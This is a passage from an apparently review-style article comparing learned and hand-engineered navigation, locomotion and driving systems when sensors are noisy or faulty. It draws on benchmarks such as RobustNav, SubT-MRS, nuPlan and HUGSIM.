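Removing the sensor noise alone helped little. At 3 frames a second, a robot that turns 90 degrees a second rotates 30 degrees between images, and its camera sees only 70 degrees, so nearly half of each view is new. A higher frame rate helped more than removing all the noise, but the program worked well only with both changes. As in the experiments of Mishkin and colleagues, it would have been better to ignore the camera. A method that just added up the robot's intended movements succeeded on 16.2% of the journeys.

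Karkus and colleagues also compared hand-written and learned parts inside the same algorithm, a particle filter. The filter keeps many guesses about the robot's path and gives more weight to those that fit the latest images. On journeys recorded by their own navigation robot, the filter succeeded 21.9% of the time with hand-written models of the robot's movement and sensors, and 77.1% with learned ones. Versions that mixed the two scored in between. But the hand-written models were simple and used only the middle row of each depth image, so better engineering might have closed part of the gap.

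The ranking reversed on recordings from a car with a good camera. ORB-SLAM's typical errors on two long drives were 7.6 and 8.7 metres, while the learned system's were 83.5 and 15.8 metres. The learned system was designed for indoor robots and had few examples of road turns to learn from.

### Learned localization restores performance

The entries that did best in the 2020 challenge estimated their own position. The winner, described in *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (2020), used a mapping network trained on noisy images and a learned estimator of the robot's movement, and it reached 29.0% of its goals. A later system by Karkus and colleagues reached 64.5% by combining their learned particle filter with a hand-written planner and controller.

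Zhao and colleagues raised this to 71.7% with visual odometry, which estimates the robot's movement by comparing two successive images. They took a policy trained with exact positions and replaced the missing sensor with a separate odometry network. After each movement, the network estimates the shift and turn, and the software uses them to update the direction and distance to the goal. Training the network took a million pairs of images, compared with a billion or more frames for the policy. Even without further training of the policy, the combination reached 69.8%.

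In validation tests, the success rate was 61% with a plain odometry network and 82% with the full version. The largest gains came from randomly switching off parts of the network during training and from using a separate network for each of the robot's three movement commands. Sorting the depth readings into ten one-metre bins also helped a little, since a small error then has no effect unless it pushes a reading into the next bin.

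Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the depth noise was hardly visible in the images but produced holes and false blockages when they projected the points onto a floor plan, as a hand-engineered mapper does. They normalized the projection to reduce the effect and supplied it as one of several inputs, so the network could learn how much weight to give it.

Even so, the 82% was well below the 97% that the policy reached when given its true position. Errors in the estimated movements add up, and the robot will stop in the wrong place if its estimated position wrongly puts it at the goal.

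### Faults in the colour camera

The challenge changed many things at once, but in *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) changed one at a time and gave the robot its exact position. They trained agents on clean images for about 75 million frames, then tested them with faults in the colour camera. The faults never affected the depth camera on robots that had one. The table gives the share of goals reached, using the most severe setting for faults that have levels.

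| Fault in the colour images | Colour only | Colour and depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 95.7% |
| Out of focus | 75.9% | 99.1% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% |
| Narrower field of view | 42.5% | 89.1% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% |

The agent with both cameras seems to have relied mostly on depth. That protects it well if only the colour camera fails, but mud or fog could affect both cameras on a real robot.

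Depth helped less in a harder task, where the robot had to find an object such as a television without knowing its own position. There, speckle noise reduced success from 35.6% to 18.6% even with a clean depth camera, presumably because the robot needs colour to recognize the object.

The damage to navigation was also hard to predict from ordinary vision tests. Speckle noise was the worst fault for an image classifier, which identified 7.8% of pictures correctly with speckle and 19.7% with dirt on the lens. But for the navigating robot, dirt was much worse than speckle. Dirt stays in place from frame to frame, so the robot may repeat the same mistake at each step.

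General remedies gave mixed results. Training on randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images raised the success rate from 42.5% to 71.7% when the field of view was narrower, but lowered it from 33.6% to 23.9% when there was dirt on the lens. Some agents kept training without rewards after the fault appeared, by predicting how an image had been rotated. This raised the success rate with dirt on the lens to 61.1%, but lowered it with a cracked lens from 82.1% to 60.4%.

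Training the agent further with rewards while the fault was present worked much better. After about 166,000 steps, roughly 0.2% of the original training, the agent reached 91.8% of its goals with dirt on the lens. The images evidently still contained most of the information it needed. This result is an upper limit on what adaptation could achieve, because a robot in use seldom has a reliable reward to learn from.

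Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the map-building winner of the 2020 challenge, but no hand-engineered pipeline. When the system had exact positions and both cameras, dirt on the colour lens did not reduce its success rate (94.8%, against 92.5% without dirt). Under the challenge's conditions, where the system had to estimate its position from the images, replacing the usual colour noise with dirt reduced success from 65.9% to 41.6%. The two tests used separately trained versions of the system, but the difference suggests that exact positions can hide much of the harm from a bad camera.

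More recent agents have the same weakness. *NavTrust* (2026) tested seven current methods that follow spoken-style instructions or search for objects. Faults in both the colour and the depth images substantially reduced their performance.

### Moving hazards and exact sensors

*Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (Tuisov and colleagues, October 2026) describes Iceland, a benchmark in which a simulated robot has to cross a field of rotating "sprinklers" without getting wet. The robot's readings are always exact, and the test scenes come from the same distribution as the training scenes, so the benchmark provides no evidence about sensor noise or distribution shift. It tests a different kind of uncertainty by varying how far the robot can see and whether the sprinklers rotate at a constant or a randomly changing speed.

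For constant speeds, the hand-engineered planner was A*, which searches for the shortest safe path through space and time. For changing speeds, it was UCT, a tree search that simulates many possible futures before each decision and spends more time on the promising ones. The learned policy trained with PPO for 200 million steps in each condition except the simplest, where it trained for 120 million. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenes.

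| Rotation speed | View | Method | Goals reached | Mean path length | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Full | A* | 100% | 114 | 39 s before starting |
| Constant | Full | PPO | 85.3% | 135 | 0.003 s per decision |
| Constant | Limited | A* | 96.4% | 117 | up to 5.7 s per replan |
| Constant | Limited | PPO | 81.3% | 136 | 0.003 s per decision |
| Changing | Full | UCT | 52.1% | 183 | 0.1 s per decision |
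| Changing | Full | UCT | 75.6% | 199 | 1 s per decision |
| Changing | Full | PPO | 76.3% | 152 | 0.003 s per decision |
| Changing | Limited | UCT | 74.8% | 200 | 1 s per decision |
| Changing | Limited | PPO | 75.9% | 150 | 0.003 s per decision |

When the hazards were predictable, A* reached more goals and took shorter paths. Limiting the robot's view lowered both methods' success rates by about 4 percentage points. But with the limited view, A*'s slowest replan took up to 5.7 seconds on average, and a sprinkler turning at 10 degrees a second moves 57 degrees in that time. A robot that cannot stop and wait may not be able to use a plan that takes this long to compute.

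When the rotation speeds changed at random, the learned policy was much faster and took shorter paths. Its success rate was clearly higher only when decisions had to be quick. With 0.01 seconds per decision, the tree search reached 14.0% of its goals in full view. With one second per decision, the tree search was less than 1.2 points behind the learned policy, a difference that could be chance, though Iceland and colleagues credit the policy with a higher success rate.

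Iceland and colleagues conclude that unpredictable hazards, more than limited visibility, determine which kind of method works. The hand-engineered results are hard to attribute to the hazards alone, because the algorithm changed along with them. The tree search's results also depended on its design. It reached 75.6% of its goals when it held each steering choice for five steps, but 15.6% when it chose again at every step. Iceland and colleagues did not test A* with frequent replanning based on each sprinkler's current speed, although the speeds change only gradually. They suggest that model predictive control, belief-space planning or chance constraints might do better than the tree search.

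## Do the results hold on physical robots?

The results hold only partly on physical robots. In real homes, systems that build maps worked as well as they had in simulation, while an end-to-end policy lost about half of its success rate. But learned policies trained with realistic sensor errors did well in fast flight and in walking over rough ground. The flying and walking robots also kept several hand-engineered modules, so their success supports hybrid pipelines more than fully learned ones.

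### Searching for objects in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* compares three systems on the same wheeled robot in six unfamiliar homes. In each of 60 searches, the robot had to stop within a metre of an object such as a bed or a toilet, within 200 steps and with no more than 20 collisions. The classical and modular learning systems, introduced earlier, both build maps and differ only in how they choose where to explore. The third, an end-to-end policy, takes colour images, depth images and an object label for each pixel, and outputs movement commands. It learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in simulation.

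| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular learning | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, version that did best in simulation | 77% | 0% (10 searches in one home) |
| End-to-end, version tested in all six homes | 48% | 23% |

The study's summary reports that success with end-to-end learning fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in homes, but the two figures belong to different policies. The researchers trained four versions and tried each one ten times in a single home. The version that scored 77% in simulation never succeeded there, so they tested the version that did best, with three successes, in all six homes. That version's success rate fell from 48% in simulation to 23%, a retention of about one half.

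The simulated robots also had 500 steps, compared with 200 for the physical robots, but this explains little of the drop in success rate. Only eight of the 46 failed end-to-end searches ran out of steps without exceeding the collision limit. If all eight had succeeded with more time, the success rate would still have been 37%.

The modular system's lead over the classical one could be due to chance. Their outcomes differed in ten searches, of which the modular system succeeded in eight and the classical system in two. Both systems used the same learned network to recognize objects, so the "classical" system was hand-engineered mainly in its exploration rule and path planner.

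The map protected the modular system because the exploration policy receives the map instead of camera images. The map is a top-down grid of 5-centimetre cells, with one layer for each type of object and others for obstacles and explored areas. A simulated couch and a real one look different on camera, but once recognized, they fill similar cells. Recognition depends on the images, so the researchers used a network trained on real photographs, which they could replace without retraining the exploration policy.

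The end-to-end policy had no such protection. An object-recognition network that the researchers trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images but 0.10 on real ones (mean average precision, with a maximum of 1). An end-to-end policy trained on simulated images probably suffers similarly, and it has to act on real images at every step. It also depends on the camera's field of view, which was 79 degrees in the simulation benchmark and 42 on the robot, so the researchers had to retrain it for the new camera. The map-based systems needed no change.

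Depth errors still got into the map and caused five of the modular system's six failures and half of the classical system's twelve. In some searches, noise made a doorway appear blocked on the map when the robot approached it at an angle, like the false obstacle in the earlier doorway example. In another, a reflection in a mirror added a second bed to the map. The simulation benchmark had perfect depth images, so it could not have revealed these failures.

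All three systems in the study got their position from a separate lidar-based localizer, so they did not have to estimate it themselves, the problem that caused most agents to fail in the 2020 Habitat Challenge. The researchers also did not test an end-to-end policy that receives object labels and depth but no colour images, so the results don't show whether direct control or the use of colour images caused more of the harm. Training the end-to-end policy with simulated depth noise made it worse in the real world, probably because the simulated noise did not match the noise from the robot's camera.

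### Flying fast among trees

Simulated depth errors helped when they matched the real camera's errors. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) trained a drone policy entirely in simulation, on depth images computed from pairs of simulated camera views. These images had the same kinds of gaps and errors as images from the drone's real stereo camera.

The policy receives a depth image, the drone's velocity and orientation, and the desired direction. It outputs three possible paths for the next second, each with an estimated collision cost, and a model predictive controller follows the best one. The network replaces only mapping and planning, although Loquercio and colleagues call the approach end-to-end. Conventional software still computes the depth, estimates the drone's motion and controls the flight.

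The real drone made 56 flights through forests, snowy mountains, ruins and buildings, none of which were in its training data. It never crashed at 3 or 5 metres a second. In natural surroundings, it succeeded in eight of ten flights at 7 metres a second and 60% of flights at 10 metres a second.

No mapping-and-planning pipeline flew the same routes. For comparison, the researchers cite 2.29 metres a second as the highest average speed of similar drones in similar surroundings. They also sent a commercial drone, the Skydio R1, towards a gap about 80 centimetres wide. It stopped in front of the gap twice and hit the wall once, while the learned policy got through in all six attempts. However, the Skydio was following a person, and its designers may have programmed it to avoid such narrow gaps.

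The controlled comparison between the learned policy and two hand-engineered systems took place in simulation. FastPlanner builds a map from several depth images and plans a path through it. Reactive uses only the latest depth image to choose from a fixed set of manoeuvres. In a dense forest, all three systems completed every run at 3 metres a second. At 10 metres a second, the learned policy completed 60% of runs and the other two completed none.

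In a second test, the drone had to fly through a narrow gap in a wall. At 7 metres a second, the learned policy succeeded in eight of ten runs and the other systems failed every run. But the researchers had given the policy extra training for this test, on 100 scenes with similar walls.

To separate delay from depth noise, the researchers flew the simulated drone towards a single pole. They calculated the highest speed at which it could still get out of the way:

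*v* = *s*/(*t*ₛ + *t*ₚ + *t*ᵣ + *t*ₘ)

Here *s* is the distance at which the camera sees the pole reliably (6 metres), *t*ₛ is the wait for the next image (66 milliseconds), *t*ₚ is the processing time, *t*ᵣ is the time to tilt the drone (125 milliseconds), and *t*ₘ is the time to move sideways past the pole (243 milliseconds). Processing takes 10 milliseconds for the learned policy and 65 for FastPlanner, so their speed limits are 13.5 and 12.0 metres a second. FastPlanner's extra processing time therefore lowers its limit by only 1.5 metres a second.

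The drone then flew with exact depth and with depth computed from stereo images.

| System | Exact depth | Stereo depth |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | No failures up to 7 m/s, 60% success at 10 m/s | Same up to 7 m/s, 10% lower at 10 m/s |
| FastPlanner | No failures up to 5 m/s, worse above | No successes at 5 m/s or above |
| Reactive | No failures up to 5 m/s, worse above | 30% lower at 7 m/s |

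Even with exact depth, both hand-engineered systems failed at speeds far below their theoretical limits because of their planning. Reactive had no manoeuvre sharp enough, and FastPlanner often commanded the drone to stop too late. FastPlanner's developers had demonstrated it only at up to 3 metres a second, so these speeds were well outside its intended range.

Stereo noise then reduced FastPlanner's success at 5 metres a second from 100% to zero. Loquercio and colleagues attribute this to its noise filter, which adds an obstacle to the map only after it appears in two or three images. But waiting for two more images takes about 133 milliseconds, which by the formula above lowers the speed limit only to about 9.5 metres a second, so something else must have contributed. The errors may have kept the pole off the map for longer than three images, or the late attempts to stop may have become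 more common.

The methods ranked differently when the errors were in the estimated motion. The researchers added velocity and orientation errors of the size they had measured in real flights. At 3 metres a second, the learned policy was unaffected, FastPlanner did slightly worse and Reactive did much worse. At higher speeds, the learned policy's performance fell by between 5% and 10%. Building a map from several images seems to offer some protection against noise, but it takes time.

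### Walking when the terrain data is wrong

A walking robot can check its terrain data by touch. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the four-legged robot ANYmal. The robot's lidar or depth cameras feed a hand-engineered map of ground heights, and a learned policy receives 208 samples from the map around the feet. The map is often wrong. Tall grass looks like solid ground, reflective floors look like trenches, and slipping feet disturb the position estimate, which distorts the map.

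Miki and colleagues trained the policy in two stages. First, a "teacher" policy learned to walk in simulation with exact data on the ground, friction and contact forces. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only body sensing and corrupted ground heights. In 60% of cases, the height errors were typical of normal mapping. In 30%, the heights around each foot had large offsets, like those caused by position drift or soft ground. In the other 10%, the noise was strong enough to make the map useless. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain from these inputs.

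The student combines its two sources in a component called a belief encoder. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, first turns the body sensing and terrain data into a provisional summary *b*′. From this summary, a second network computes a weight α between 0 and 1 for each terrain feature *l*. The final belief is

*b* = *g*(*b*′) + α*l*

where *g* is another small network. If α is close to 0, the direct path from the terrain data to the belief is closed, and the robot relies on body sensing and memory. The weight has a role similar to the Kalman gain, except that training sets it and it can change whenever the terrain data conflicts with what the legs feel.

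In tests with deliberately misleading obstacles, the physical robot stepped on a foam block that looked solid. Its internal estimate of the ground height dropped on contact and stayed corrected after it lifted the foot. It walked into a transparent block as if the floor were flat, then raised its estimate and changed its gait. With its sensors covered, it bumped into the first stair but climbed up and down without falling. It also completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without a fall. The hike took 78 minutes, about the time a hiking guide suggests for people.

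The adjustable weight seems to help more with using good terrain data than with coping with bad data. In simulated tests on high steps, it reduced the difference between the student's and the teacher's actions by 16% when the noise was small and by 7% when it was large. On a grid of uneven blocks, the reductions were 14% and zero. The memory and training with noise therefore probably provide most of the protection against bad data.

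Miki and colleagues compared their robot's policy with an earlier learned policy that walks by body sensing alone, not with a classical controller. The earlier policy began to fail at steps of 20 centimetres, while the new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres and walked twice as fast on flat ground. This shows the value of terrain sensing, not of learning. The researchers argue that classical controllers are vulnerable because they assume an accurate map, but they did not test one on the same ground.

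Miller, Fahmi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, compare learned and model-based control. Their policy learns to imitate movements computed by a model-based optimal controller. They report that it is less sensitive to errors in the state estimate than model-based controllers are, and outperforms them in some cases. They tested it outdoors on the Mini-Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, and in simulation on a humanoid.

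Later work extends learned terrain sensing to other robots. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) applies the belief encoder to two-legged walking. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing*, Plozza, Apostol and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a small four-legged robot together with a network that estimates the robot's motion. The physical robot climbed 17.5-centimetre steps every time and 22.5-centimetre steps 80% of the time. It did equally well with and without camera-based position tracking, which the researchers credit to a carefully placed extra depth sensor.

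*Learning Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) measured how the performance of learned humanoid controllers declines as sensor noise increases. The paper's own controller combines a teacher policy with a world model that reconstructs the clean state from noisy readings. The table gives the average terrain difficulty each controller mastered in simulation.

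| Controller | No noise | 100% noise | 200% noise | Retention at 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.29 | 7.21 | 6.52 | 79% |
| Without the world model | 7.79 | 5.22 | 3.99 | 51% |
| Without the teacher | 6.50 | 4.03 | 3.10 | 48% |
| PPO with terrain sensing | 5.94 | 3.15 | 2.32 | 39% |
| Body sensing only | 3.60 | 2.14 | 1.45 | 40% |

The full system did better under the strongest noise than the PPO policy did without noise. However, every controller in the table is learned, so the result does not show whether a classical controller would do better or worse. The policy without terrain sensing lost 60% of its score, presumably because the noise also affected its body sensors, and falling back on body sensing helps only while those sensors work well.

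On real stairs, the full system climbed several steps and the PPO policy collapsed, but Sun, Cao and colleagues give no success rates for this comparison. They also operated the robot outdoors for about six hours.

### Tracking position in darkness and smoke

Four robots running Miki and colleagues' controller also competed in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. They walked more than 1,700 metres through dust, fog and smoke without a fall, though a robot can stay upright and still lose track of its position.

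Zhao, Gao and colleagues (*SubT-MRS Dataset*, 2023) collected sensor recordings from that competition and other difficult places, and ran an open-loop contest for position-tracking software. The table gives the average distance from the true path, in metres, for the four winning camera-based systems.

| Condition | Learned (DVI-SLAM) | Classical (VR-SLAM) | Classical (ORB-SLAM3) | Hybrid (LET-NET with VINS-Mono) |
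|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light, first recording | 1.06 | 1.08 | 5.77 | 1.02 |
| Low light, second recording | 1.64 | 2.05 | 7.83 | 1.13 |
| Overexposure | 0.50 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
| Flashing light | 0.44 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 2.34 |
| Smoke | 0.15 | 10.53 | 5.37 | 3.76 |
| Outdoors at night | 0.83 | 7.69 | 10.77 | 11.82 |
| Computing time per iteration | 183 s | 0.14 s | 0.02 s | 0.06 s |

The learned system was far more accurate in smoke and outdoors at night. In low light, it was about as accurate as VR-SLAM and slightly less accurate than the hybrid. But it took 183 seconds per iteration, far too slow to steer a moving robot. The contest set no time limit that would have ruled it out, and the classical systems might also have improved with minutes of computing time.

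The hybrid's average error is 3.19 metres over all nine recordings, three of them simulated. A summary table in the same paper gives 1.093 metres, apparently a misprint, and ranks the hybrid second. At 3.19 metres it ranks third, behind VR-SLAM at 3.04 metres. Adding a learned component therefore did not reliably improve the classical tracker.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Zhao, Gao and colleagues argue that a sudden jump in the estimated position can crash a drone even if it hardly changes the average error, so they also scored how accurate and complete the estimated velocities were. The learned system scored 0.47 out of 1. ORB-SLAM3 came second with 0.16, although it had the largest position errors, and VR-SLAM and the hybrid both scored about 0.08.

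All five winners in the lidar category were hand-engineered. The most accurate had an average error of 0.59 metres but took 51 seconds per iteration. The next most accurate had an error of 0.66 metres and took an eighth of a second, which is fast enough for a robot to use. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera. It has more trouble in places without distinctive shapes, such as long corridors.

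No entry met the requirements in a third category, which was for systems that combine cameras and lidar. In some of its recordings, data from one sensor and then the other repeatedly cut out, so the software had to detect the loss and switch to the other sensor. Zhao, Gao and colleagues conclude that current systems cannot actively select the most informative measurements.

### When learning helped

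The drone and the home robot both trained in simulation, but the drone's training inputs were much closer to its real sensor data. Such a close match is easier to achieve for some inputs than others. ANYmal's policy receives 208 ground heights, and engineers can model the errors in these with a few random offsets. A 640-by-480 colour image contains more than 900,000 numbers, which depend on the surfaces and lighting throughout the house. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* calls it an open problem whether domain randomization can cover the appearance of whole homes.

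Learning also helped more when the robot had little time. In the simulated forest, the learned policy had an advantage only at higher speeds. The home robot moved 25 centimetres at a time and updated its map and path at every step, so a slower method was only a small disadvantage. Learned software is not always faster, though, since the learned position tracker took 183 seconds.

Walking robots have a further advantage because touching the ground reveals errors in the terrain map. A drone cannot safely check for a branch by touch, and a home robot that sees a second bed in a mirror may cross the room before detecting the error. The belief encoder's ability to discount bad terrain data may therefore not carry over to robots that lack an independent way to check that data. Even ANYmal can fail when contact would come too late. If a cliff edge hides the ground beyond it, the policy treats the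 surface as continuous, and the robot may step off.

None of these results shows how well a hand-engineered system designed for the same conditions could do. For flight, a fairer test would use a mapping pipeline built for 10 metres a second and tuned on the same stereo errors as the learned policy. For walking, it would run a current model predictive controller and a learned policy on the same robot with the same faulty terrain map.

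## Which drives better when perception is imperfect?

In a November 2026 experiment, the best hand-written driving planners beat the learned planner of UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model. Both kinds of planner used the same imperfect perception networks, so the comparison is closer to a fair test than any available for flight or walking. But UniAD dates from 2023, and the experiment added no camera noise. The corrupted-sensor results later in this section all come from learned drivers, so we can't tell from them whether a hand-written planner would have done better.

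### The ranking with perfect perception

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues' hand-written planner PDM-Closed beat learned planners on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from recorded traffic. The benchmark gives each planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, so it tests only planning. PDM-Closed generates several candidate trajectories with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead, and follows the one with the highest score. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) points out that PDM-Closed's scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own, an advantage the planner would not have on the road.

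The table gives recent nuPlan scores (out of 100) from Look's comparison. Reactive traffic responds to the car, while non-reactive traffic replays its recorded paths.

| Planner | Kind | Standard set, non-reactive | Standard set, reactive | Hard set, non-reactive | Hard set, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned with rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
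| PLUTO | Learned with rules | 92.9 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | not given | not given |
| Look's best planner | Hand-written | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |

Planners that combine learning with rules score highest in every column. In reactive traffic, rule-based refinement raised the Diffusion Planner's score by 10 points on the standard set and 13 on the hard set. In non-reactive traffic, it added only 4 and 3 points. PDM-Closed leads the purely learned planners on the standard set, but CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning, is only 1.5 points behind. The hard set was selected to contain scenarios that are difficult for PDM-Closed, which partly explains its low scores there.

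### Sixteen hand-written planners on learned perception

Outside such a benchmark, a planner has to work with whatever the perception software outputs. NeuroNCAP, a 2024 safety test in a photorealistic simulator, gave an early hint that simple rules could do well under those conditions. According to Look, a plain braking rule applied to UniAD's detections scored higher on that test than UniAD's own planner. Because a braking rule can't steer around an obstacle, Look tested complete planners.

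UniAD contains learned modules that track other road users, map the road, forecast movements and predict which areas will be occupied. Its learned planner uses the internal features of these modules to choose a trajectory, and an optimizer then pushes that trajectory away from areas likely to be occupied. Look replaced only UniAD's final plan and left the model itself unchanged.

The hand-written planners received the modules' explicit outputs: tracked objects with six-second forecasts, predicted occupancy, and a top-down mask of the drivable road. They also received the car's own motion and a command to go left, right or straight, but no detailed map. They and UniAD's planner each sent six waypoints, half a second apart, to the same controller. The experiment therefore compares a hybrid pipeline with an end-to-end one.

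Each of the sixteen planners combines one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to choose the car's motion along it. The path methods are:

- **Reference line:** follow the road and ignore obstacles.
- **A\*:** search a grid of half-metre cells for the cheapest path.
- **Hybrid A\*:** search only paths that a car can steer, and check its full outline against obstacles.
- **RRT\*:** grow a tree of random points, with a minimum turning radius.

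The motion methods are:

- **Lattice:** compare many smooth trajectories with different sideways offsets and final speeds.
- **Optimization:** adjust steering and acceleration over the next three seconds to minimize a cost, starting from several initial guesses.
- **Distance-time search:** keep the path fixed and search for a speed profile that avoids every forecast position.
- **Dynamic window:** try the speeds and turning rates that the car can reach within half a second.

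The closed-loop test used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from 3D reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. It has 436 scenarios. A run ends at the first collision, when the car completes or leaves its route, or after about 100 seconds. The score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average rating for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0.

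| Path | Lattice | Optimization | Distance-time search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | **41.8** | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's and seven scored lower. Six of the gains and two of the losses exceeded two standard errors. The best planner, hybrid A* with optimization, gained 9.7 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is too large a gain to explain by selecting the highest of sixteen noisy scores. Look had tuned the planners on another dataset and did not adjust them for HUGSIM.

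The range from 26.2 to 41.8 shows how much depends on a hand-written planner's design. All sixteen had fewer collisions per step than UniAD's planner, but only the two best also completed more of the route. The others drove more slowly and completed less of it. The planners with distance-time search barely accelerated from the starting speed of one metre per second.

A different planner did best in open-loop testing. On recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, the lattice on the reference line came closest to the human driver's path, with an average error of 0.735 metres, compared with 0.871 metres for the HUGSIM winner and 0.947 metres for UniAD's planner. Part of the hand-written planners' advantage on this measure comes from starting each plan at the car's measured speed and acceleration. The collision ranking depended on the checking method. With a strict check, the lattice planner's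 plans collided in 0.14% of cases and UniAD's in 0.53%, but with a coarser check, the rates were 0.75% and 0.28%.

### Where the gain came from

Look then compared the best hand-written planner with UniAD's planner for each type of inserted car.

| Inserted car | Hand-written planner | UniAD's planner | Gain ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
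| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering towards the test car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the hand-written planner hit it in 13. Hybrid A* usually treats a stationary car as an obstacle on its grid and finds a path around it. The optimizer compares each planned position with the forecast positions of moving cars, so it can wait, follow or make room.

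This method fails when the forecasts are wrong. UniAD does not forecast that a car will turn towards the test car, so whether the two collide depends mostly on timing. In the largest losses, UniAD's faster planner had already passed when the other car arrived, but the slower hand-written planner was still in that car's way. The hand-written planner also left the route more often at turns, because UniAD's road mask often lacked the branch the planner needed to take.

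UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the hand-written planner completed the route, and Look attributes these crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so either perception or planning could be to blame. In the remaining 20, the hand-written planner hit no car but did not complete the route.

Attributing the 31 crashes to the planner is reasonable but not certain. The two planners used the same perception network, but they drove differently, so the network received different images. A slower car may have had a clearer or longer view of the obstacle. To determine the cause of the 131 shared crashes, Look would have had to repeat the runs with the exact positions of the other cars, which he did not do.

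The hand-written planner's more cautious start can't be the whole explanation for its gain. After one second, it was moving at 2.2 metres a second and UniAD's planner at 3.5. But it gained 4.0 points in the 133 scenarios where it was slower by more than 1.5 metres a second over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points in the 110 where the speeds differed by less than 0.5. The two groups may contain different kinds of scenario, though, and slowing UniAD's planner down by the same amount would be a more direct test.

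The hand-written planner may have benefited more from HUGSIM's scoring than from caution. The scoring ignores the direction of traffic, so a planner loses no points for entering the oncoming lane to pass a stopped car. On nuPlan, which penalizes this, paths found by search did worse than the map's route with most motion methods. The HUGSIM winner scored 81.6 on the standard non-reactive set, 8.4 points below the lattice planner following the map's route.

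The main limitation is that Look tested only one end-to-end model. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports a driving score of 45.81 for UniAD on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports 97.71 for a recent system, although the benchmark versions may differ. On the same HUGSIM scenarios, WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9, ahead of the best hand-written planner. WA-JEPA has its own perception, so its lead doesn't show that its planning is better. Hand-written planners might outperform it if they could use its perception.

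### Sensor faults in closed loop

UniAD's perception errors in HUGSIM came from ordinary weaknesses of the network and from rendered images. Nobody has repeated Look's substitution with a dirty lens or a noisy camera, but Bench2Drive-Robust, a May 2026 benchmark, does add such faults in closed loop. It covers camera failures, errors in the car's measured motion, and control delay (Guo and Song, *Hidden Hazards*, 2026).

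**Camera and lidar faults.** *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested five learned drivers on ten Bench2Drive routes with severe Gaussian noise in the images. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during use without correct answers to learn from, raised all five driving scores, which combine route completion with penalties for traffic violations. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found flaws in other parts of the benchmark's evaluation, which a later section covers. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated because, for models with several adapted versions, the result comes from the version that scored highest on these same routes. Adaptation also worsened results in some scenes in the open-loop tests.

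Many real faults damage only one sensor, or part of one. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, built a learned driver that can discount the damaged part. During training, their software simulates eight camera faults, such as mud and blur, and five lidar faults, such as a blocked wedge of the view. It records how badly each fault damages each part of the input. Two networks, one per sensor, learn to predict this damage as a variance for each cell. The driver then multiplies each cell's features by a weight

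exp(−η*V*)

where *V* is the predicted variance and η is a learned constant. If η is 1, a cell with a variance of 0.1 keeps 90% of its strength and one with a variance of 3 keeps 5%. A second weight shifts trust between the camera and the lidar.

The variance works much like the noise setting *R* in a Kalman filter, but the network estimates it separately for each part of every image. In closed-loop CARLA tests, the system had better driving scores than learned systems without this weighting, whether the fault affected the camera, the lidar or both. The test routes and fault severities were new to the system, but it had trained on most of the kinds of fault. If the network does not recognize a fault, it could assign a low variance to the faulty data, which would then keep its full influence.

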